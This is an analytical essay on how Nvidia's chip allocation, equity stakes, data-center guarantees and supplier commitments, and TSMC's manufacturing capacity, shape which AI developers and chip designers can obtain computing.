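Omdia's figures don't show Nvidia punishing Amazon and Google for building their own chips. Their purchases from Nvidia grew about 3.9 and 3.4 times, respectively, between 2023 and 2024, slightly faster than Microsoft's. In November 2026 Google was also among the first clouds to receive Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, along with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Amazon was not, which might be a sign of punishment or might only reflect when Amazon wanted delivery. Customers do seem to fear punishment, and that fear could influence them even if Nvidia never acted on it, but there is little evidence that Nvidia delayed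 anyone's chips for this reason.

Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that authorities in the European Union and China had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocates supply. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Justice was investigating whether Nvidia made it hard to switch to other suppliers and penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said that it had not received a subpoena, that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. The department does not seem to have announced any findings, and no antitrust lawsuit appears to have followed. The absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence about what Nvidia did, because American law leaves a supplier fairly free to choose among customers who are not its competitors.

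A separate Justice Department investigation, still open in November 2026, concerns Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian buyer of Nvidia chips suspected of helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Huang resigned on November 12 after press reports about personal relationships, including one with a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later and said there was no risk to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's own investigation continues. None of this shows that Megaspeed got chips ahead of other buyers.

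The case does show how hard it is for a supplier to keep chips from a particular buyer. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia's chips afterward, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If those figures are right, a developer that Nvidia wanted to exclude might also get chips through someone else, at least in modest quantities.

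### Shortage and glut at the same time

In August 2026 Nvidia forecast its revenue a full year ahead for the first time, expecting growth of about 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, points out that this figure reflected the supply Nvidia had secured, not what customers wanted. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that revenue would double based on customers' forecasts.

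Martin, not Nvidia, estimated from this that the company would leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion for the current fiscal year, and 30% of that is $123 billion. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress raised the growth forecast to 75% in November. If customers' forecasts had not changed, the gap on the same base would be about $103 billion.

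Around the same time, people renting out Nvidia's chips were having trouble finding customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in late November. Brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out reserved servers they no longer needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30%. On December 1, Kress said demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026).

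Both accounts could be accurate, because the unsold capacity is in existing servers, while Nvidia's shortfall concerns systems it will build in 2027. But customers' forecasts are weak evidence of a shortage, because a shortage gives customers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose ten developers need 100 chips each, and a supplier with only 700 shares them out in proportion to requests. Anyone who asks for more gets more, so they all ask for 200. Each still gets 70, but the supplier now sees demand for 2,000 chips when the real need is 1,000. Something like this happened to the network equipment maker Cisco, which wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after its customers' orders collapsed. Nvidia protects itself to some extent by insisting on purchase orders, which commit customers in a way that forecasts do not, but Kress's remark about doubling was about forecasts.

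If the shortage lasts, Nvidia can keep choosing which buyers to supply. Turning away a $1 billion order costs it nothing when another buyer is waiting. The buyer it turns away would also have trouble going elsewhere, because Google's and Amazon's chips need the same scarce memory. Nvidia had $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers in October 2026, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. Huang agreed with Patel that competitors would find it hard to make commitments on that scale.

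In a glut, refusing the same order would lose Nvidia roughly $750 million in gross profit, based on its reported gross margin of about 75%. The refused developer could rent idle servers from a cloud company without asking Nvidia. Those servers would be better suited to running models than to training the largest ones, because that training takes tens of thousands of connected chips in one place and idle servers may be scattered across many sites. The newest chips could also stay scarce while older ones sit idle, so Nvidia might still be able to give one developer a head start of some months.

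The $390 billion in commitments would then become a burden, because Nvidia would have to turn those supplies into products and sell them. If its revenue reaches about $720 billion in the next fiscal year and costs take 28% of that, the commitments cover nearly two years of supplies. Nvidia would have less reason to ration chips and more reason to help customers pay for them.

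## Nvidia as investor in and guarantor of competing AI developers

By the middle of 2026, Nvidia was helping customers pay for chips on a large scale. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it had spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months ending July 26, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. It held $99 billion of such investments and had promised to invest another $25 billion. It was also guaranteeing other companies' rent, signing leases on data centers that it expected to hand over to others, and promising to rent computing capacity that cloud companies could not sell.

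Much of this money supports OpenAI and Anthropic, which are direct competitors. The funding might help both companies keep competing, but it might also give Nvidia a reason to care which one succeeds.

### The letter of intent with OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would invest the money in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems, with a target of at least 10 gigawatts. The letter wasn't binding, and the companies never signed a final contract. In early 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's next funding round, with no payments tied to gigawatts deployed.

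Critics called the original plan circular, because OpenAI would have spent Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. Such a deal can give Nvidia shares at a discount. If Nvidia buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends all of it on Nvidia chips, then at a gross margin of 75% the chips cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make, so it gets $10 billion of shares for $2.5 billion. An outside investor would pay the full price, so Nvidia can afford to back a developer that others consider too risky. In a chip shortage the discount disappears, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer for cash.

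If demand for AI failed, Nvidia, like OpenAI's other shareholders, would lose what it had paid for its shares. It would lose a large customer at the same time.

The letter also raised the concern that OpenAI would get chips ahead of its rivals. Nvidia answered that its investments would not affect supply to other customers, and that every customer would remain a top priority whether or not Nvidia held a stake in it. Outsiders can't check this assurance, and it covers chips but not credit. Nvidia's money could help OpenAI order chips early, as it helped CoreWeave do.

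### Why Nvidia came late to Anthropic

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, in a deal that also included an investment by Microsoft. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing on Nvidia systems from Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia said in its quarterly results that month that Anthropic would run and scale on Nvidia's infrastructure for the first time. Nvidia pays Anthropic for shares, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips. If Anthropic could not pay, Microsoft would have the chips and no customer for them, and Nvidia's shares in Anthropic would be worth much less than it paid.

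In the April 2026 interview with Patel, Huang called the failure to fund Anthropic earlier "my miss". He had assumed that AI developers could raise money from venture capital firms, as other startups do. He later realized that no such firm would put $5 billion or $10 billion into an AI lab. Google and Amazon invested early, and Anthropic used their computing in return. Huang doubted that Nvidia could have matched them even if he had understood the problem, but said he would not make that mistake again.

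Huang also claimed that Anthropic accounts for all the growth in Google's and Amazon's AI chips. That must be an exaggeration, since Google trains its own models on TPUs, but it shows how much he thinks an early investment can influence a developer's choice of chips. In Hart and Tirole's model of a shortage, an industry can consist of competing pairs, each with one supplier and one developer. Anthropic's ties to Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's to Nvidia, had begun to look a little like such pairs. Nvidia made them less exclusive by investing in Anthropic too.

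Huang told Patel that Nvidia tries to invest in all the leading model companies and deliberately avoids picking winners because of its own history. Nvidia began as one of about 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, with a design he called "precisely wrong". Anyone choosing among them would have ranked it near the bottom, but it was the only one to survive. The previous November, he had defended the investments on more commercial grounds, as a way to keep all the top models running on Nvidia's chips. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

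Nvidia's commitment to OpenAI was three times its commitment to Anthropic, and smaller labs got far less than either. At early 2026 valuations of about $850 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic, the full commitments would have bought roughly 3.5% and 2.6% of the two companies, respectively. Both stakes are far below the 44% of each developer that would have made exclusion profitable in the earlier example.

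Nvidia's gains on all its shareholdings came to $23.7 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, about a sixth of its profit before tax. A fall in the value of AI companies would therefore hurt Nvidia even before those companies bought fewer chips.

### The guarantee in Ohio

Patel also asked whether Nvidia wanted to be in the financing business. Huang said no, and that he would rather work with companies already in that business. Four months later, Nvidia signed one of the largest guarantees in the AI industry.

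SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own a data center campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia will guarantee up to $105 billion in connection with the first 4.25 gigawatts and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI systems exclusively, with limited exceptions.

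Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the guarantee to a car lease in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount if the driver stops paying. OpenAI owes SB Energy the rent. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay, Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and what SB Energy recovers from a new tenant or a sale. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment.

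The cap works out to a little under $12 billion for each of the nine data centers. Suppose one of them has a guaranteed value of $12 billion when OpenAI defaults. If another developer takes over the lease on terms worth $12 billion or more, Nvidia owes nothing. If the best offer is worth $8 billion, Nvidia pays the $4 billion difference, which OpenAI has promised to reimburse. Nvidia is most likely to need that reimbursement when OpenAI is insolvent and could probably repay little of it.

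So Nvidia's loss would depend on why OpenAI failed. If customers had moved to Anthropic or Google, either company might well want the site. If customers had lost interest in AI, nobody would pay the old rent, and Nvidia could owe much of the $105 billion while its own sales collapsed. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), a briefing for large investors, points out that Nvidia's revenue depends on the tenant it is guaranteeing, and the value of the buildings depends on demand for Nvidia's chips.

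The guarantee is more closely tied to OpenAI than Dina's headline suggests. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that the company's support covers defined parts of the rent and power payments, as well as the value of the site. The support ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Until then, SB Energy's lenders can rely partly on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's.

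The original proposal was larger than the eventual deal between Nvidia and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, described reported talks on a $250 billion guarantee of OpenAI's data centre debt and $350 billion in financing for chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading when that news came out, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. Investors worried that Nvidia was paying for demand for its own chips. Nvidia responded to the charge of circular financing by saying that OpenAI will pay the lease.

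Nvidia has a lot to gain if OpenAI does well. It estimates that equipping the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity once would take about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a 75% gross margin, even the lower figure would yield $112 billion in gross profit, more than Nvidia's maximum liability under the guarantee. The site could also need new chips several times in 20 years. But Nvidia would probably have made some of those sales at other sites without the guarantee.

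The guarantee doesn't give Nvidia much reason to shut out OpenAI's competitors. Nvidia would lose money if OpenAI failed, so in a crisis it might offer OpenAI easier payment terms or earlier deliveries. But Nvidia doesn't earn more under the guarantee when OpenAI beats a healthy rival, and such a rival would be the best replacement tenant if OpenAI failed.

A default would, however, give Nvidia an unusual amount of say over which developer got the site. According to the company's filing, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, Nvidia could take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year. If Nvidia took over the lease, it could be deciding who got several gigawatts of computing.

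### The lease in Texas

Anthropic's largest known arrangement of this kind gives Nvidia a more direct role. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay the cloud company Lambda $35 billion for computing at a data center in Nueces County, Texas. Nvidia supplies the chips, has invested in Lambda and holds the lease on the building, which is being built by Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that also develops data centers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Strikes $35 Billion Cloud Deal as Nvidia Deepens AI Infrastructure Role* (2026) summarizes the report.

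Anthropic pays Lambda, which needs that money to cover the chips and its other costs. Nvidia is the tenant of the Texas building and owes Hut 8 rent from the start of the lease, whether or not Anthropic is paying Lambda, unless Nvidia passes the lease to another company. In Ohio, by contrast, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia's July accounts list $20 billion of future data center leases, lasting about 15 years, that the company expects to reassign. The accounts don't identify the sites, so it isn't clear whether the Texas building is one of them.

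| Arrangement | Who pays whom | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares, $30 billion | Nvidia pays OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia computing | Nvidia and OpenAI's other shareholders |
| Anthropic shares, up to $10 billion | Nvidia pays Anthropic, which rents Nvidia systems from Microsoft | Nvidia on its shares, Microsoft on idle chips |
| Ohio campus, up to $105 billion | OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy | Nvidia up to its cap, then SB Energy and its lenders |
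| Texas data center, $35 billion | Anthropic pays Lambda, and Nvidia owes rent to Hut 8 | Lambda on the lost contract, Nvidia on the rent |

Nvidia could survive large losses on these commitments. In August 2026, its guarantees, the leases it expected to reassign and its promises to rent capacity from cloud companies totaled about $165 billion. That was less than nine months' profit at the time, when Nvidia was earning close to $60 billion a quarter, though it would earn much less in a severe slump.

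### The AI Compute Partnership

OpenAI and Anthropic can negotiate their own deals with Nvidia. A startup that needs a few thousand GPUs usually rents them from a cloud company, which may have trouble borrowing enough to buy them. Even a long contract with a startup may not satisfy a lender, because the startup could fail within two years. In July 2026, Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership, a program for these cloud companies.

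The cloud company buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia commits to renting their capacity, typically for six years. The cloud company may withdraw that capacity from Nvidia whenever another customer will pay more. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, and under certain conditions Nvidia also receives a share of what they pay.

Suppose Nvidia commits to paying $100 million a year for all the capacity in a new data center. If the cloud company sells 70% of it to startups, Nvidia owes the remaining $30 million, minus its share of the revenue. If the startups take only 20%, Nvidia owes $80 million and gets computing capacity that its own researchers can use. The cloud company can count on about $100 million either way, so a bank can lend against Nvidia's promise without assessing the startups. Nvidia has not disclosed its share of the revenue.

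Nvidia named two partners in its July announcement. Sharon AI, an Australian company, planned to install up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus planned up to 170,000 at a campus in Batam, Indonesia. Nvidia gave Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of companies that need this capacity. All three help other businesses run or adapt AI models. By July 26, Nvidia had committed $36 billion under the program.

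Smaller developers need credit as much as they need chips. Google can pay for a data center out of its profits, while a startup's cloud provider may be unable to borrow at a reasonable rate. Nvidia narrows that difference by backing the provider with its own credit.

On August 27 the *Journal* reported that in return, Nvidia had told some cloud companies they could rent the chips only to customers it approved. It had also indicated that it preferred the capacity to go to several smaller AI companies rather than one large customer. Some potential partners objected to how much control Nvidia wanted. Some of Nvidia's own employees told customers that the program might attract antitrust scrutiny, and Nvidia had paused some deals the week before, according to Deborah Sophia's summary of the report for Reuters.

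Nvidia replied that the program was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treats this as a denial, but the statement doesn't address whether Nvidia had paused any particular deal. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the deals. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) notes that no regulator had opened an inquiry into the program at the time.

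If the reported terms are accurate, they are some of the clearest evidence that Nvidia has tried to influence which AI companies can use its chips after it has sold them. An ordinary sale gives Nvidia no such control, since a cloud company that owns its GPUs can rent them to anybody the law allows. Nvidia apparently wanted to spread chips among more AI companies, which would tend to equalize them. But it could also have used its right to approve customers to refuse a developer it disliked.

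Nvidia was meanwhile looking for other lenders, and in August it announced preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. These firms would provide the money and judge the risk themselves, while Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of the value of some projects. This arrangement is closer to what Huang had told Patel he wanted, but it may help smaller developers less, because the lenders will probably prefer customers with good credit.

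### Does Nvidia want many rivals?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis (and not the Patel who interviewed Huang), argued in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang is deliberately creating a "multipolar world" by funding neoclouds and small AI labs. Nvidia earns the same today from a GPU it sells to CoreWeave as from one it sells to Google, but in five years a strong CoreWeave would weaken the position of Google's and Amazon's chips. Patel expects many of the companies Nvidia supports to fail, but a few to become strong competitors.

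Large buyers threaten Nvidia because they can spread the cost of designing a chip over many units. Huang told his interviewer that a customer saves little by leaving Nvidia, since companies that help design custom chips have margins of about 65%, compared with Nvidia's 70%. But the total saving grows with the size of the order. A chip that costs $9,000 to make sells for $30,000 at a 70% margin and about $25,700 at 65%, a difference of $4,300. If designing an equally good chip costs $1 billion, a customer has to buy about 230,000 to break even. A customer that needs a million saves $3.3 billion after paying for the design. If ten customers need 100,000 each, none of them can recover the design cost on its own, so Nvidia keeps all their business.

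So Nvidia has a good reason to prefer many medium-sized customers to a few giants. The reported terms of the AI Compute Partnership fit this explanation. If Nvidia had wanted only quick sales, it would have welcomed one large, reliable tenant, which would have reduced its risk of paying for empty capacity.

Dylan Patel said Nvidia would be in trouble if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the only models that mattered. The amounts going to OpenAI and Anthropic fit that concern less well, since Nvidia has committed up to $40 billion to shares in the two companies. The most Nvidia could owe on the Ohio guarantee is nearly three times everything it had promised under the AI Compute Partnership by late July. The first phase in Ohio would hold about seven times as many GPUs as Sharon AI and Firmus plan to install combined, and those two companies will divide their GPUs among many customers.

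One way to reconcile the two is to assume that Nvidia is mainly worried about customers that can do without its chips. OpenAI has been developing its own chip and has a supply deal with AMD, while Anthropic relies heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips. Paying to keep both developers on Nvidia hardware weakens those alternatives, even if it also makes two large customers larger. The exclusivity clause in Ohio supports this reading because it reserves the site for Nvidia's systems, not for any particular developer.

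A simpler explanation is that Nvidia invests where it expects to sell the most chips. It values its opportunity with OpenAI at roughly $600 billion through 2030, and no group of startups could place orders that large. This explains Ohio and Texas without any plan to shape the industry, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia would turn away a single large tenant in favor of several small ones. That preference is the best evidence for Dylan Patel's theory, but the account of it comes from anonymous sources describing a program that Nvidia may since have changed.

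Either motive gives Nvidia reason to keep several leading developers in business, since it would have less bargaining power if only one remained, but little reason to help a small lab catch up. Nvidia helps OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, which can pay for its own data centers, while startups get a chance to rent far fewer chips.

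## TSMC, which manufactures nearly every competing AI chip

TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, including Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's AI chips. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on an October 2026 call that everyone in AI works with TSMC, according to Zhang's (张) Chinese account, *台积电法说会*.

### Why rivals share a manufacturer

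Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips designed by other companies, and it sells none under its own name. Samsung and Intel also manufacture for others, but both sell their own chips, so a customer may have to show its designs to a competitor.

Size is another reason AI chips end up at TSMC. A factory prints many chips on each round wafer of silicon, and tiny defects land on the wafer at random. In a simple model, the fraction of chips that work is

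Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of a chip in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. Compare a phone processor of 1 cm² with an AI chip of 8 cm² at two factories, one with twice as many defects as the other.

| | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 defects per cm² | Increase in cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 1 cm² | 90% work | 82% work | About 10% |
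| AI chip, 8 cm² | 45% work | 20% work | About 120% |

Designers can switch off the faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest, so the real penalty is smaller. Still, a phone company can tolerate a slightly worse factory much more easily than Nvidia or Google can.

TSMC has good reason to serve all these rivals. If developers switched from GPUs to TPUs, TSMC would lose orders from Nvidia and gain them from Broadcom, which helps Google turn its designs into finished chips. TSMC also has no AI developer of its own to protect, unlike the integrated supplier in Hart and Tirole's model. And if only one big customer survived, it could bargain harder over prices and reduce TSMC's high gross margin, which was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

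TSMC supplies competing AI chip designers but cannot yet make enough chips for all of them. In June 2026, Wei told shareholders that TSMC would need a long time to meet demand but would keep its prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). As with Nvidia's fixed prices, some customers who would pay more must then go without, and TSMC has to choose which ones. By October, supply chain sources thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

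### Booking a chip years ahead

A company designing an AI chip for TSMC to make has to choose a process generation early. TSMC's recent generations are, from oldest to newest, N5, N3 and N2. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350 all use N3, and analysts believe Google's recent TPUs do too. Moving a finished design to another foundry means redoing much of the work, which can take a year or more.

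The customer then reserves wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that TSMC will begin processing each month. An advanced wafer spends several months in the factory. The customer also has to reserve packaging capacity and buy memory separately. Large customers sometimes pay in advance to secure all this.

The number of chips a company can build depends on whichever input runs out first:

Q = min(W × w, K × k, M / m)

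W is the number of processed wafers, each with enough working silicon for w chips. K is the number of packaging wafers, each of which fits k chips. M is the number of memory stacks, and each chip needs m of them. If w is 20, k is 15 and m is 8, a company that wants 300,000 chips needs 15,000 processed wafers, 20,000 packaging wafers and 2.4 million memory stacks. If it gets all the wafers but only half the memory, it can build only 150,000 chips, and it can't use half of its silicon until more memory arrives.

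Wei has said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). Huang was more optimistic in his interview with Patel the same month. He said no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years once suppliers believe the demand is real, and that if he can convince TSMC, ASML will be convinced too. His example was CoWoS. He said the industry had doubled CoWoS capacity several times and people no longer talked about it much.

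They may be describing different things. TSMC can add some capacity faster than it can build a factory, for example by converting N5 equipment to N3, as it is doing in Taiwan. New N3 factories take longer. TSMC expects one in Tainan to start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. A developer that discovers in December 2026 that it needs far more chips in 2027 will mostly have to get ones that would otherwise have gone to other customers.

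TSMC has to decide how much to build before it knows whether customers' forecasts are right. It therefore plans capacity with its customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. It has also sent staff to check the construction and power supply of American data centers. These checks help protect it from inflated orders like those that hurt Cisco.

### A partnership without a contract

Huang also told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC, which have worked together for almost 30 years, "don't have a legal contract". He said Nvidia sometimes gets the better deal and sometimes the worse one, but that he can trust TSMC completely.

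He probably meant that no general agreement governs the relationship, since Nvidia also reports large purchase commitments to its suppliers, including foundries. If so, Nvidia's future share of TSMC's output depends heavily on trust and on each company's need for the other. A rival that suspected Nvidia of having priority could not find out by asking a court or regulator for the contract. Nvidia would also have little legal protection if TSMC decided to give more of its new capacity to Google.

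Wei denied favoring some customers while capacity was short, according to the Ground News headline *TSMC Chairman C.C. Wei Denies Customer Favoritism Regarding Tight 1Q26 Capacity*. TSMC does not publish its allocations, so outsiders cannot verify this. As with Nvidia's queue, even a neutral rule could favor customers that order early or pay in advance.

### Who has the capacity

N3 accounted for 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and N2, the newest process in volume production, accounted for 8%. TSMC doesn't break these figures down by customer. Trade publications reported in 2025 that Apple had reserved nearly half of the first N2 capacity, mainly for phones. Patel described Nvidia as the largest customer on N3 and one of the largest on N2.

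He also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use 60% of N3 capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Until now, AI chip production has grown partly by taking capacity from phone and computer chips. If the estimate is right, the number of N3 wafers for AI could double in 2027 with only a 40% increase in total N3 output. In 2028, displacing every remaining product would give AI just 16% more wafers. AI companies would then compete almost entirely with each other for N3, and further growth would have to come from new factories or newer processes.

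Packaging estimates are more detailed but older. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast how customers would share the industry's 2026 CoWoS capacity, most of it at TSMC.

| Customer | CoWoS wafers, 2026 forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 595,000 | 60% |
| Broadcom, for Google and others | 150,000 | 15% |
| AMD | 105,000 | 11% |
| Marvell, for Amazon and others | 55,000 | 6% |
| Alchip, for Amazon | 50,000 | 5% |
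| MediaTek, for Google | 20,000 | 2% |

Nvidia was thus due to get about four times as much packaging as Broadcom, even though both could buy from TSMC. The forecast is a weaker guide to how much computing power each company's chips will provide, because chips differ in size and speed. It also predates much of the 2026 boom, so the actual shares may be quite different.

### Exclusion without a refusal

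A chip designer could be shut out even if TSMC and the memory makers were willing to supply it. If Nvidia has already reserved most of their capacity for the next two years, they may have none left for a newcomer.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from almost $100 billion in the latest filings when Patel interviewed Huang in April 2026 to $390 billion in October. The October total was more than twice the revenue TSMC expects from all its customers in 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

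Much of this money is for memory. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported $160 billion in memory commitments, about 57% of all Nvidia's supply commitments at the time. Memory makers have been raising prices, and Kress told analysts that the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations, according to Martin. Nvidia is well placed in both markets, because rising memory prices favor the richest buyers and TSMC's stable prices favor those that ordered early.

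In October 2026 Nvidia announced billion-dollar deals with six more suppliers. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the deals cover packaging, testing, optical parts that carry data between chips, and substrates, the bases on which packaged chips sit. The suppliers include Amkor, which packages and tests chips, and the substrate makers Ibiden and Unimicron. The new capacity will become available in 2027 and 2028.

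These deals could help or hurt rivals. If Nvidia reserves an existing production line, AMD and Google can't have the units it takes. If it pays for a line that nobody would otherwise have built, rivals lose nothing directly and may be able to use the line later. Suppose a substrate maker has capacity for 100 units and Nvidia pays it to add 50. Rivals that were getting 40 units can still get them. But if the supplier was going to add 30 anyway and sell them to whoever asked, Nvidia has added only 20, and rivals have lost their chance at the other 30. It is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth, because suppliers were already expanding.

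Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* takes the harsher view that Nvidia's purchasing effectively denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. Some reports support this. In January 2026 Wei said cloud companies had told him that silicon from TSMC was their bottleneck. Around the same time, trade publications reported that Google had cut its 2026 target from about 4 million TPUs to about 3 million because it couldn't get enough CoWoS. Google doesn't publish its TPU output, so the figures are hard to check. Even if they are right, Google may have lacked capacity because it underestimated demand and ordered late.

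Nvidia may simply need the parts, since it couldn't meet all of its own customers' demand. That would set it apart from Alcoa in its alleged deals with power companies. The difference matters for judging Nvidia's intentions, but if Google can't get the parts, it ends up with fewer TPUs either way.

American law would make a complaint difficult. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of driving it out of business by overpaying for logs. The Supreme Court ruled that the sawmill had to show that the competitor's costs had risen above its lumber prices and that the competitor was likely to recover the losses later. Nvidia's margins are so high that it would be very hard to show that paying more for memory made it sell chips at a loss. A rival might have a better case if Nvidia's deals barred suppliers from serving anyone else.

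The effect on AI developers is less clear than the effect on chip designers. Google can buy Nvidia's GPUs when it runs short of TPUs, and Anthropic can rent them. If Nvidia takes packaging capacity that would otherwise have gone to Google, a larger share of the world's AI chips will be available to any developer, which might narrow the gap between Google and developers without their own chips. But Nvidia would also decide how to allocate that larger share. If it held 80% of packaging instead of 60%, TSMC's willingness to serve everyone would protect developers less, because a developer that Nvidia refused to supply would have to rely on chips made with the remaining 20%.

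Buying ahead also tends to reinforce itself. Huang told Patel that suppliers invest for Nvidia because they know it can sell whatever they make. A startup with an equally good chip can't offer that assurance, but Google and Amazon can, because they have plenty of cash and can use the chips themselves. That makes them much better placed than a new chip company to compete for capacity.

### Could Samsung or Intel take the orders?

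Intel may offer the most immediate help, but mainly with packaging. Its EMIB technology connects chips through small pieces of silicon embedded in the substrate, while the standard form of CoWoS puts a large sheet of silicon under all of them. A company could have TSMC make its wafers and Intel package them. TSMC's managers told analysts in July 2026 that competitors' packaging helps TSMC sell wafers because packaging is scarce, according to StatementDog's bilingual transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

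Some investors fear that customers who use Intel for packaging will move their wafer production there too. Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* calls this overblown because TSMC is quickly expanding its own packaging. In October, Wei said TSMC was mass-producing packages with five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he thought no other company could do so.

Intel is less proven as a manufacturer of advanced wafers. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that Intel would keep outsourcing some of its own advanced chips to TSMC. That might reasonably make a developer hesitate to rely on Intel's factories.

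Some chip designers avoid the worst bottlenecks. Cerebras, which has a large supply deal with OpenAI, makes a single chip from almost a whole wafer and needs neither CoWoS nor stacks of high-speed memory, though TSMC also makes those wafers.

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab, which might have become a competitor to TSMC. TSMC is now discussing whether it could use the project's capacity. Wei said several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to run the factory. He added that TSMC didn't intend to leave business to others.

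Samsung is the closest to a full alternative to TSMC, because it makes advanced wafers, packages chips and produces the memory they need. In 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. Nvidia used Samsung for its 2020 generation of gaming GPUs, then returned to TSMC for the next one in 2022, so a large designer can switch manufacturers, though it has to wait for a new design. TSMC's chairman, Wei, who has an interest in playing down the competition, told reporters in June 2026 that TSMC's South Korean competitor had set itself a goal 20 years ago of catching up within ten years, and called it "totally a pipe dream" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

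Anthropic has reportedly explored making chips with Samsung. It already uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, but TSMC makes all three. A Samsung chip would be Anthropic's first real protection against a shortage at TSMC, or against Nvidia reserving too much of TSMC's output. Designing the chip and producing it in quantity would take years, so it could do little about a shortage in 2027. Samsung also needs lithography machines from ASML, and TSMC says equipment makers are already short of parts.

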